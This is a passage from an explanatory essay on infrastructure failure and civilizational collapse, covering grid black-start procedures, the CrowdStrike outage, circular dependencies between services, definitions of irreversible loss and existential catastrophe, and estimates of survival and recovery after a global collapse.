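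The true losses would probably be greater than the model predicts. The researchers had no suitable worldwide data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge of older methods, and they expected most of the factors they left out to increase the losses. Many farmers buy new seed every year from large companies, for example, and few have cattle trained to pull a plough. An earlier estimate, based on existing studies, was that yields would fall by 60 percent.

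The model also has technical weaknesses. It predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which the researchers did not expect and attributed partly to possible problems in the data. It tends to overestimate yields where they are already low, so it may understate losses there. More fundamentally, it compares different places at about the same time, whereas the scenario involves the same farms suddenly losing their inputs. Yields in a region that has never used tractors may be a poor guide to yields in Iowa a year after the tractors stop. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the general finding that the most industrialised farming would lose the most.

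Even a 48 percent fall in yield would not necessarily starve half of humanity. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that only 55 percent of the world's crop calories feed people directly, and that most of the rest goes to animals. If people ate the crops that now feed livestock, the remaining harvest could in principle provide almost as many calories as they get today. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed a switch to a mostly vegan diet for this reason. They also assumed that enough transport would survive to deliver supplies to farms and food to consumers. Without it, people in cities could starve even if there were plenty of grain in the countryside.

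The study estimates harvests on the assumption that industry stays shut after the first year, so it does not test whether engineers could restore the grid or whether civilization would recover. The extra year of fuel could be very valuable if people used it to restart power stations, or to prepare for farming without them by building wagons and simple tools. ALLFED's 2025 review of its work also describes research on replacing a few essential services, including modifying ordinary vehicles to generate electricity from wood gas, a fuel made by heating wood, and converting household ovens into wood-burning stoves. A society that could feed itself and heat its homes in these ways would no longer depend on its old stocks, however long the grid stayed down.

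An outage could outlast all of these stocks and kill much of the population, yet still not meet Cumming and Peterson's one-generation criterion if the survivors rebuilt within a few years.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and the crashes disrupted some banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected machines could not stay on long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and encrypted machines often needed a separate recovery key. Even so, CrowdStrike reported six days later that more than 97 percent of the Windows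 machines running its software were back online.

This failure was geographically broader than the Iberian blackout, affecting organisations on nearly every inhabited continent, and it disrupted many services at once. But Microsoft estimated that less than 1 percent of all Windows computers crashed, and most people and businesses in the affected countries could carry on as usual. The failure therefore looks much larger when measured by the number of countries or sectors affected than by the number of machines.

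Mutual aid was of limited use in the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft and CrowdStrike sent engineers and published instructions, but most organisations had to rely on their own technicians, and companies that might have lent staff were often repairing their own crashed machines. Recovery was still quick because the hardware was undamaged, the repair was simple, and the technicians had electricity, phones, working roads and enough unaffected computers to look up the instructions.

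Stored supplies made little difference to some of the services involved. An airline cannot store flights, so passengers lost service as soon as its systems failed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while several competitors recovered much sooner from the same update. The difference came largely from how quickly each airline could get its crews and aircraft back into the right places once its computers were working.

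If the update had destroyed the computers instead of crashing them, the failure would have been just as broad at first but lasted much longer. Manufacturers ship about 260 million personal computers a year, so replacing 8.5 million would have taken about 12 days of the world's production, plus the time to deliver them and recover the data. Replacing a billion would have taken nearly four years, assuming the factories could run without the computers they had lost.

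The length of a failure is also a poor guide to whether service can be restored. Ireland's banks reopened after six months because they still had their buildings, records and staff. A power station that has lost its engineers and control equipment may be beyond local repair after a single day.

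## Loss of the capacity to restart

Most large power stations need electricity before they can generate any. A small number can start without it, and after a total shutdown engineers use these to bring back the rest. If those few stations run out of the supplies they rely on, a region can lose the ability to restart its grid even if every power station is undamaged.

### How black start works

A coal-fired station needs electricity to crush the coal, blow air into the boiler, pump cooling water and run the control room. Most generators also need some current to create their magnetic field. The grid normally supplies all of this. *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor et al., 2019) reports that many US power companies had given little thought to doing without it until November 1965, when a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the United States and Canada.

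*Electric Grid Blackstart* (O'Brien, Cassiadoro and colleagues, 2022) showed that the main types of power station differ greatly in how much electricity they need to start and how quickly they can do so.

| Type of station | Electricity needed to start, as a share of capacity | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 0.5–1% | 10 minutes to an hour |
| Simple gas turbine | 1.5–2% | 30 minutes to an hour |
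| Coal or oil | 7–8% | 12 hours if still hot, 24 if cold |
| Nuclear | 7–8% | Several days |

Hydroelectric stations are the best suited to black start because their water is already behind the dam, and many have a small extra turbine that staff can start by opening a valve. Gas turbines can start from a battery or a diesel generator, but they also need gas under pressure in the pipeline or oil in a tank. Of the black-start units registered in North America, 60 percent are gas turbines and 37 percent are hydroelectric.

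Nuclear stations make a restart harder. US rules forbid them to operate without two separate power supplies, and they need electricity for cooling even while shut down, so grid operators have to send them power early. Wind and solar farms are unreliable for starting a grid because they depend on the weather, and most lack the electronics to set one up by themselves. Large batteries can supply the initial power. In California, the Imperial Irrigation District used one to start a 44-megawatt gas plant.

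Gracia and colleagues described how operators rebuild a grid from these first stations:

1. Operators find out which lines, substations and power stations still work, and set the circuit breakers so that they know the state of the whole network.
2. Staff at a black-start station use a diesel generator, battery or small turbine to power its pumps and controls, and then start the main generator.
3. Operators connect the station to a line that leads to a larger one, a route known as a cranking path. The electricity runs the larger station's pumps and fans until its own generator starts.
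4. They connect some customers, then more generators, then more customers, so that an "island" of working grid grows around the first station.
5. Once neighbouring islands are stable, operators join them together.

A small source can start a much larger system this way. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a 500-kilovolt-ampere diesel generator, about as powerful as a large lorry's engine, can start a 50-megawatt hydroelectric station. By the percentages in the table, that station could then start a coal station of about 650 megawatts. The real figure would be lower, because electric motors briefly draw about ten times their normal power when they start.

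Connecting customers is delicate because generation has to match demand at every moment, and a small island can tolerate only a small mismatch. Guidelines limit each new block of customers to 5 percent of the generation already running, so an island generating 200 megawatts can add 10 megawatts at a time. But after a long outage, every heater and refrigerator in a district switches on at once. A district that normally uses 10 megawatts may draw up to 100 for a few seconds and 20 for the next half hour. Waiting too long to add customers is also dangerous, because voltage rises on lines that carry little power. If operators add too much demand at once or wait too long, the island can shut down and they have to start again.

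To join two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency, adjust their timing until both alternating currents rise and fall together, and then close a breaker between them. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight islands running by 3:30 p.m. on the day of the Iberian blackout, three hours after it began. Portugal rejoined the continental system at 6:36 p.m. through a line from Spain. Power Magazine adds that solar and wind generation outside the operators' control made some islands hard to keep stable.

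### How long a restart takes

Gracia and colleagues estimated that restarting the grid in a large region could take hours to days. The South Carolina Emergency Management Division's *Black Start Operations* (2025), part of the state's plan for long power cuts, gives the longest official estimate among these sources, at 7 to 10 days or more. It warns that the grid could collapse again during the restart.

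Actual blackouts have mostly been shorter. O'Brien and colleagues listed 27 major blackouts from 2001 to 2021, and 22 of them lasted a day or less. The three that lasted more than a week all followed hurricanes or high winds. These figures probably make restarts look easier than they are, because most of the grids on the list never shut down completely. South Carolina's officials gave no calculation for their estimate, but they were planning for a catastrophe that might also damage equipment.

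Recovery from two recent national blackouts was closer to a restart from zero. In February 2025, 98.9 percent of Chile lost power, and the system took more than 10 hours to return, according to DNV's *Power Markets Weekly*. Coal stations took about a day to start generating again. In March 2026, fuel shortages shut down Cuba's entire grid, which has no connection to any other country. About ten million people were without power for roughly 29 hours.

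### Whether black-start stations are ready

In 2018 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published a review of black-start stations, conducted with NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. It covered nine organisations that run or coordinate parts of the grid. All nine had confirmed that they had enough black-start stations for their restoration plans, although several had fewer than before because old stations had closed. They had adapted by redrawing their islands, sharing stations with neighbours or changing which customers they would reconnect first. Most could also use stations outside their plans.

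This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable sample. The nine were volunteers, and the reviewers had looked for organisations with a reputation for competence in this work. The standard test was also limited. It required a station to start and energise a dead section of equipment next to it, but not to start the next station, which is a black-start station's main purpose. Some of the nine had also tested that step and used the results to correct their plans. Others said they could not test it without cutting off customers. The step can fail, as it did in South Australia in September 2016, when a black-start unit was unable to start the next unit after a statewide blackout.

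During a winter storm in December 2022, more than 150 US black-start units broke down, failed to start or lost output, and about three-quarters of them ran on gas. The grid stayed up, so nobody needed them for a restart. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) followed up with a survey of gas-fired black-start stations. Of the 79 organisations that answered its question about fuel contracts, 42 percent lacked a guaranteed gas supply, guaranteed pipeline space, or both. About half the stations could burn a second fuel, usually oil, but only a few had tested starting on it, and at least one could switch to oil only after starting on gas.

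Only 3 of the 11 regional coordinators in the survey set a minimum for backup fuel, and those that specified running times required 12 to 16 hours. A black-start station only has to run until larger stations can take over or more fuel arrives, so the gap between these requirements and South Carolina's 7 to 10 days is less alarming than it looks. But a failed restart attempt uses up fuel, and most of the stations' owners had not checked whether their oil suppliers could deliver during a blackout. The owners mainly contacted those suppliers by landline and email, which a wide blackout could disable.

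The gas companies were better prepared than this suggests. One reported that 97 percent of the compressor stations on its main pipelines burn gas from the pipeline and have backup generators. Several power companies assumed that gas would keep flowing early in a blackout. They may be right, but NERC found no analysis supporting the assumption.

### Circular dependence

The stations in NERC's survey need fuel, fuel suppliers need telephones, and telephones need electricity. When each service in a loop needs another one to be running first, they can all be intact and still be unable to start. A simple procedure shows whether a group of services is in this position:

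1. List every service that can run by itself, including on stored supplies.
2. Add every service whose inputs are all either in storage or on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.

If the final list contains every service, the whole group can restart. Otherwise, the missing services depend on one another or on something nobody can provide.

A region might have three services that depend on one another, power, communications and fuel delivery. Power stations need fuel, and they need communications because staff have to coordinate with other sites. Communications need power. Fuel delivery needs power for pumps and communications for placing orders. If all three stop and there are no stored supplies, none can restart, because each needs another to be running first. Fuel stored at the power station and charged batteries at the telephone exchange could together break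 the loop.

| Fuel at the power station | Charged telecom batteries | What can run |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Communications, then power, then fuel delivery |
| Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Communications only, until the batteries run down |
| No | No | Nothing |

The region needs both battery power and fuel to restart, so whichever runs out first sets the deadline. Suppose the batteries last 8 hours, the power station has fuel for 72, and staff need 3 hours to start the station and get electricity to the telephone exchange. They have to begin within 5 hours, before the batteries run too low. If they spend that time finding out what caused the blackout, they will be unable to use the fuel they have left. A long outage can therefore destroy a region's capacity to restart without any further damage to its equipment.

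The procedure only tests whether a workable sequence exists, so analysts also have to check quantities. Even if staff start the station in time, its 72 hours of fuel still have to last until the first tanker arrives.

If a region has a hydroelectric station that staff can start by hand without calling anyone, it can restore power first, then communications, and then fuel delivery. Except in a drought, the reservoir does not run down while the station is idle, so the region could restart after a month as easily as after a day. One such station can be more useful for a restart than several that depend on stored fuel, even if their tanks are well filled.

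The result also depends on which inputs are counted as essential. Some gas turbines use purified water to reduce pollution, and NERC was told that without it they might breach their permits. A regulator can waive that requirement, but a station cannot run without fuel. An analyst who lists everything a service normally uses will find circular dependencies that people could easily break, while one who overlooks a single essential input may conclude that a region can restart when it cannot.

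### Starting supplies

A region can lose its starting supplies, its equipment, its skilled people or the organisation that coordinates them, and some of these take much longer to replace than others.

Starting supplies are the quickest to replace. They include fuel, charged batteries and, at some stations, purified water. One tanker, a portable generator and a few satellite phones could break the loop in the three-service region within hours of arrival. If neighbouring regions have also failed, crews can pump diesel by hand from filling stations, farms and parked lorries, which might take days. These stocks would not last indefinitely, since untreated diesel usually keeps for only six months to a year.

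### Large transformers

Some equipment, such as large transformers, takes years to replace. Transformers raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near cities. Each large one can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid.

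These waits are longer than the time it takes to build a transformer. In the early 2010s, when factories had fewer orders, the US Department of Energy reported waits of 5 to 16 months. A government could probably move an emergency order to the front of the queue and have the transformer within a year, if the factory was working. The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, so a blackout confined to the country would leave most of its suppliers running. A worldwide failure would create another loop, because transformer factories need electricity.

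Companies can replace a few transformers much faster. They keep some spares, and Gracia and colleagues noted that restoration teams may take equipment from less important sites. In a 2012 test, a US team moved a set of emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, repairs took 27 days. Neither case is much of a guide to losing several hundred at once, when spares would run out and most sites would have to wait for the factories.

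### People who can operate by hand

Grid operators normally monitor and switch equipment remotely through a system called SCADA. If it fails, people have to drive to substations, read the gauges, report the readings to the control centre and open or close breakers on instruction. FERC (2017) published a staff report on restoring the grid without such systems.

Staff can lose the skill of restarting a power grid because they seldom need it. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong but deprives them of the practice they need to do it well. The first operators of an automated system may cope because they remember working without one, but their successors have never done so. Aviation has the same problem, and in 2013 the US regulator urged airlines to give pilots more practice in flying by hand. Any infrastructure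 that comes to rely on AI could have it too.

How long it takes to replace these people depends on whether anyone still has the knowledge. A company can call back retired staff within days, and an experienced operator can teach someone to work one breaker in an afternoon. A typical US lineworker apprenticeship takes three or four years. Black start is harder to learn on the job because few engineers ever take part in one, so US standards require yearly restoration training. Much of that training uses simulators, which need electricity.

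Venezuela shows that losing staff can make a restart harder without making it impossible. By one estimate, about 25,000 electricity workers had emigrated before the national blackout of March 2019. Several attempts to restore power failed, but most of the country had it back after about a week. Poor maintenance also contributed to the delay, so it is hard to say how much the shortage of skilled workers mattered.

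### The organisation that sets priorities

Somebody has to decide which station gets the first electricity and which customers wait. O'Brien and colleagues described a rule used by PJM, which coordinates the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. A neighbouring company's request for power to start a station takes priority over reconnecting more local customers. This speeds up the whole restoration but leaves local homes without power to help another company. Companies will follow the rule only if they trust their neighbours to return the favour or accept the authority of whoever gives the order.

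A government could appoint a new coordinator in a day, but making the arrangement work would probably take days if the engineers and their plans were still available, and weeks or more if they were not. A coordinator without engineers could do harm, since reconnecting an important city too early might shut down the grid island that supplies it. For this sort of reason, South Carolina's plan lets the power companies decide the order in which generation is restored, and the state's emergency team cannot overrule them.

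Weak organisation can also waste the other resources, as happened when Puerto Rico was late to request mutual aid after Hurricane Maria. On the US mainland, NERC found that current rules and business practices do not let gas companies prioritise black-start stations during a restoration. Legislators could change this in advance at little cost, but a change would be much harder to negotiate during a blackout.

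### Why grids restart anyway

Operators have repeatedly restarted grids when parts of the restart plan failed. Chile's 2025 blackout cut power to the substation that housed the main control centre of Transelec, a large transmission company. Failures in Transelec's SCADA system then ruled out a quick reconnection, according to DNV. ESIG's *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a presentation to grid engineers, adds that several black-start stations failed to synchronise with the grid. The country still had power back the same night.

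Utility workers have also restored power without their usual control systems. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Ukraine may have been unusually well placed to do this because its utility workers were used to operating older equipment manually.

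Operators can begin a restart with services only partly working. They need one station, one usable line and enough customers to keep the island stable. A radio can replace a telephone network for a few essential messages, and a single lorry can carry enough diesel for a first attempt. In the three-service example, each service was either running or not, which makes the loop look harder to break than it usually would be.

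This evidence applies only partly to a failure across many sectors. In Chile, Ukraine and Spain, operators began restoring power within hours, while batteries were still charged and tanks were still full. Roads were open, shops had food, and staff expected to be paid. Cuba is a better test of restarting without a neighbouring grid or plentiful fuel, but its outage lasted little more than a day. None of these cases shows whether a country could restart after six weeks in which fuel deliveries, communications and payments had also stopped.

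The physical minimum for a restart would still be small after six weeks, which is a good reason to doubt that a whole country would lose all capacity for one. The risk depends heavily on geography. Norway gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric stations and would have many places to start. Kuwait relies almost entirely on oil and gas, so its engineers would first have to deliver fuel without power from the grid. In both countries, the staff would need food and water for themselves and their families throughout the work. If many had left to find food and water, those remaining might be able to run a few small, separate grids but be too few to join them into a national one.

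## Irreversibility and unrecoverable collapse

If a country's engineers can run only a few small grids, the country has lost its national grid, perhaps permanently. Engineers, historians and philosophers might all call this loss irreversible but mean different things by it. An engineer might mean that nobody has the parts to rebuild the grid, while a philosopher might mean that nobody will ever rebuild it.

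### Four strengths of "irreversible"

The word has at least four meanings in writing about infrastructure and collapse.

- **Beyond present means.** The people affected cannot undo the loss with the equipment, money and skills they have now. Puerto Rico was in this position for months after Hurricane Maria.
- **Beyond a generation.** The loss lasts longer than about 25 years. According to A Happier World, a video series about humanity's long-term future, the city of Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its ancient peak population.
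- **Reversible only by replacement.** People can regain the service, but only by building something different, such as local solar power instead of a central grid.
- **Permanent.** Nobody ever regains the lost capacity, by any route.

These meanings do not fall on a single scale. A region might replace its grid with solar panels in five years, whereas Rome eventually recovered what it had lost, but only after more than fifty generations.

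| Field or author | What "irreversible" or "lasting" requires | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NIAC, on catastrophic outages | The damage exceeds the help that neighbours can give | Beyond present means |
| Steel and colleagues, on collapse | The loss is difficult to reverse, with no set period | Beyond present means |
| Cumming and Peterson, on collapse | The effects outlast a generation | Beyond a generation |
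| Ecologists, on resilience | The system has shifted to another state and will not return by itself | Reversible only by replacement, unless people can force it back |
| Philosophers, on existential risk | Humanity never regains its lost potential | Permanent |

Evidence that damage is irreversible in one of the weaker senses does not show that it is permanent. A two-year wait for transformers shows only that a power company cannot repair its grid with what it has. Even centuries without recovery may be weak evidence of permanence. In 1400, Rome had been smaller than its ancient peak for more than nine hundred years, but it later grew as large again.

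### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", according to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. His 2013 definition specified "premature" extinction and the loss of potential for "desirable future development". Greaves explained in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that "premature" is needed because humanity is bound to die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life.

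The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His definition covers extinction and two outcomes that people would survive. One is an unrecoverable dystopia, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. The other is an unrecoverable collapse. Greaves described a typical case, in which a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level and advanced technological civilization never re-emerges.

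According to Convergence Analysis, Ord counted a collapse as permanent even if "some remote chance of recovery" remained, and he deliberately left the threshold vague. He also dated an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential. That moment may come long before the worst harm, possibly while most people still have electricity and food.

These definitions depend on potential, so they differ from defining collapse as a loss of the capacity to meet basic needs. Suppose 200 million survivors of a global disaster become farmers with enough food, safe water and stable villages, and their descendants live the same way until the species dies out. Their collapse would have ended once they could meet their needs, but Ord would probably still call the outcome an existential catastrophe because humanity could have achieved much more. By contrast, two thousand years of hunger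 and violence followed by a full recovery would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe.

### Actual loss or expected loss

Greaves asked whether an existential catastrophe is an event after which humanity actually loses most of the value of its future, or one after which it can expect to lose it. She tested these definitions on a hypothetical world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, though a resistance movement has a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it.

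If the loss has to be actual, we can say only that the takeover was probably an existential catastrophe until the dictatorship has either fallen or outlasted humanity. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, because the good future remains possible. Greaves rejected this reading. She preferred to define an existential catastrophe as a large fall in the *expected* value of the future, which is the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe from the first day, even if the resistance later wins.

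Her formal condition, in a simplified form, is

V − V(C) > α × [V − V(X)]

where V is the expected value of the future beforehand, V(C) is its expected value if event C happens, and V(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggested 90 percent but considered 50 percent reasonable too.

Under this condition, whether a global collapse is an existential catastrophe depends on the chance of recovery. As an invented example, the future might be worth 100 before the collapse, 100 again if people fully recover, and 2 if the collapse is permanent. If recovery has a 60 percent chance, the expected value after the collapse is 60.8 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 2), a loss of about 39 percent. If recovery has a 1 percent chance, the loss is about 97 percent. The collapse would be an existential catastrophe if the chance of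 recovery were below about 8 percent with α at 90 percent, or below about 49 percent with α at 50 percent. Two people could therefore agree on what had happened to the world's cities and power stations but disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

Greaves added a refinement to distinguish a catastrophe from the discovery of one. Suppose survivors learn from a geological survey that they have no usable fuel left. They would expect a much worse future, but the survey would not have removed any fuel. She therefore preferred to compare what would happen with and without an event, rather than ask how news of it should change people's beliefs.

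She also noticed that a large fall in expected value need not be permanent. If a sadist created an enormous number of people, tortured them for a few decades and then died, the total loss could be as great as from extinction, even though life afterwards returned to normal. She suggested that a definition could require permanence to exclude such cases, since the dangers that worry researchers in practice are all permanent.

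### Would anyone survive?

A civilization can recover from collapse only if enough people survive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) defined civilizational collapse as the simultaneous failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's critical systems, including power, water, transport, telecommunications, industrial farming and effective government. Her definition does not require the loss to be irreversible, so she could ask separately what would happen next.

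She considered three disasters and judged how likely each was to cause extinction within about a generation, if civilization collapsed.

| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
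| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubted that civilization would collapse at all, and most of the experts she consulted thought it extremely unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere. If all the systems did fail, she expected people to hoard and fight over what was left. The remaining food and goods would then support a smaller population for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm, hunt and gather. She expected tens of millions to survive indefinitely.

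Some evidence counts against this optimism. The more than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died after becoming trapped in the Arctic because they did not know how to feed themselves there, although Inuit hunters had lived in the region for generations. But Rodriguez estimated that 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest still had the land and supplies they needed, at least 50 million people would have the knowledge and the means to grow their own food.

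Her argument also relies on the survivors being scattered. If n groups each have an independent probability q of dying out, the probability that all of them die out is qⁿ. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45 percent, but Rodriguez found it implausible that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

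The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledged, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A ruined climate or a new disease could affect every group at once. If there is a 5 percent chance of something that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent, however many groups there are. Still, places differ so much in climate, remaining supplies and exposure to disease that a single cause would have to be extraordinarily severe to kill everyone. Rodriguez estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

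### Would the survivors rebuild?

Humanity could survive a collapse without recovering from it, and Rodriguez's essay set aside the possibility that civilization might stagnate for centuries or suffer a second catastrophe. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates that rebuilding would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, if people had to start again as hunter-gatherers. The estimate includes around 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop complex pre-industrial states and 500 to industrialise. The figure for states comes from a study of 23 regional histories.

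Jehn estimated how long each step would take if it happened, not how likely it was. He assumed favourable conditions throughout, and no single society has followed the whole path he describes. He was fairly confident that farming societies would develop into complex states again, because this had happened independently in places as far apart as China and the Americas. Ord made a similar argument in *The Precipice*, counting at least seven independent origins of civilization.

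Jehn was less sure about the beginning and end of the path. Modern humans lived without farming for most of their roughly 200,000 years, and then people in several regions independently invented it within a few thousand years of one another. One explanation is that farming needs the warm, stable climate that followed the last ice age. If so, these inventions show that people readily take up farming in a good climate, but they are little evidence of what people would do in a bad one.

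Industrialisation began only once, in Britain. This single case is weak evidence about whether it requires rare luck, because British methods spread too quickly for any other region to industrialise independently. A society that can copy existing technology industrialises much faster. China, for example, cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years. Jehn did not expect survivors of a global collapse to have this advantage, since there would be no industrial countries left to learn from. This may be too pessimistic, because survivors would still have books and broken machines to study.

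Most survivors would probably not need to start as hunter-gatherers, because they would inherit fields, domesticated crops and animals, and metal tools, and for a while some of them would remember how everything worked. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considers a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity. According to A Happier World's summary of the chapter, the world's population would fall to 80 million, its level in about 2500 BC, but many buildings, machines and tools would remain, and the survivors, some of them engineers and chemists, would probably re-industrialise.

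### Fuel, skills, conflict and climate

MacAskill's main reservation is coal. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach with simple equipment, and much of the world's most accessible coal is now gone. A Happier World warns that a population of 80 million would find it incredibly hard to industrialise if the remaining coal became hard to reach.

The same objection is weaker for metals. Burning coal destroys it, but much of the iron and copper already mined is still in buildings, vehicles and rubbish dumps. Jehn noted that survivors could melt down refined metal instead of extracting it from ore. Ord argued that depletion might even make a second attempt easier, because abandoned mines would give access to coal that eighteenth-century miners could not have reached. But many deep mines would flood, and survivors would need pumps to drain them.

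They could also use water power and charcoal. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, which shows that this works on an industrial scale, although Brazil also has roads, electricity and plantations of fast-growing trees. A shortage of coal therefore seems more likely to slow industrialisation than to prevent it. The evidence is thin, because no country has yet industrialised without coal, oil or gas, whether domestic or imported.

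Lost skills could be a bigger obstacle than lost materials. A manual can explain how to make steel, but a reader who has never worked with hot metal will waste a lot of metal while learning. If rebuilding starts within a few years, experienced workers can teach others. After a human lifetime, nobody would remember the old systems, and some instructions might no longer make sense. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) discusses "recovery kits" that would preserve essential knowledge for survivors, and notes that such a kit is useful only if people can find and understand it. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault does something similar for farming. It stores more than a million seed samples, but people would need a way to reach an Arctic island to collect them.

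Conflict, isolation and climate could each interrupt a recovery. Survivors might fight over the best farmland, possibly with weapons left from before the collapse. They might also avoid one another for fear of disease. Rodriguez considered this one of her main uncertainties because isolated groups could become too small to sustain themselves. In her scenarios, the cooling after a nuclear war would last about a decade at most. Warming from greenhouse gases could last for thousands of years, so it is a more plausible cause of permanent loss, but only if it made farming impractical almost everywhere.

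Haydn Belfield reviewed these arguments in his chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on the script from A Happier World, he wrote that extinction following a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, but nobody can rule them out. He thought it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. If they were much worse than today's, humanity could rebuild its power stations and factories and still lose much of its potential.

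Belfield's cautious optimism about recovery seems about right for a collapse that leaves millions of people alive and a climate suitable for farming. The case for a return to farming and organised states is fairly strong, because both have arisen many times, but a return to industry depends much more on how much knowledge and equipment survives.

Past recoveries are a poor test of these arguments because they all followed local disasters. Hiroshima had its water pumps working within days of the atomic bomb and regained its population in about a decade, but the rest of Japan was there to help.

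### A model with built-in recovery

Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures for civilization over 1,000 years. They mainly wanted to know how long a technological civilization might be detectable from other planets, so they measured its "duty cycle", the share of time it is active.

Each simulated civilization has a level of technology, T, and a stock of resources, R. While it is active, T rises by a fixed amount each year and R falls by a fixed amount, δ. It collapses if R runs out or if a random disaster strikes, which has the same probability every year. A collapse has these effects:

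- T falls to a fraction of its previous level, and R falls to zero.
- Nothing changes for a set number of years.
- R then returns to a fraction, r_f, of its original value, and growth resumes.

The researchers ran each future 200 times with small random variations. Two futures without resource depletion or disasters never collapsed. A third, in which people merge with their technology, avoided collapse in about two-thirds of runs. The other seven collapsed every time, and their civilizations were active for 38 to 91 percent of the period. The rate of depletion and the fraction of resources restored usually made the most difference, but in one high-risk future the probability of a disaster mattered more.

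One scenario, "Living with the Land", shows how directly these results follow from the assumptions. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so they last 240 years. After each collapse, activity stops for 100 years, and then 60 units return, which last 24 years. Over 1,000 years, the initial 240 years of activity and six later periods of 24 years add up to 384 active years, almost exactly the published 38 percent. If 80 percent of the resources returned each time instead of 10 percent, the same arithmetic would give 700 active years.

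The model shows that long-run activity can depend more on what survives a collapse than on how often collapses happen. It is not evidence that civilization would recover, because its equations assume that every collapse ends after a set delay. That delay ranges from 20 to 100 years in the futures that can collapse, whereas Jehn estimates that a complete restart would take thousands of years.

The parameter values are also assumptions, as Blanco and colleagues made clear, and some look odd. "Living with the Land" describes a low-impact society but has the fastest depletion of all ten. The share of technology that survives would probably be one of the most important factors in a real collapse, but it has almost no effect on the results because technology plays no part in restoring resources in the model.

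### The probability of a permanent loss

Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treated recovery as uncertain. They required an analyst to name the functions that matter, measure how far society has lost them, and say how much restoration would be enough, but set no numerical threshold for collapse. They called a collapse irreversible if people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, which need not resemble today's.

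They also held that failing to recover by a given date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Researchers who find that a society has not recovered after 100 years should report exactly that. To call the loss permanent, they would have to explain why every realistic route to recovery will remain closed. The disappearance of all farmable land would explain this, but a long period of poverty would not.

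For existential risk that arises through a catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki used the expression

p(1 − Q)

where p is the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe and Q is the probability of avoiding every permanent endpoint if that catastrophe happens. The endpoints are extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human control over the future. With invented numbers, if p is 1 percent and Q is 90 percent, the risk is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 percent. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would cut the risk to 0.05 percent, and so would raising Q to 95 percent. Total existential risk also includes permanent losses that happen without any such catastrophe, which have to be added separately.

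The expression follows from the basic rules of probability, so it is correct for any values, but it does not provide those values or explain how a catastrophe would lead to a permanent loss. It is mainly useful for preventing people from confusing the probability of a catastrophe with the probability of an existential catastrophe.

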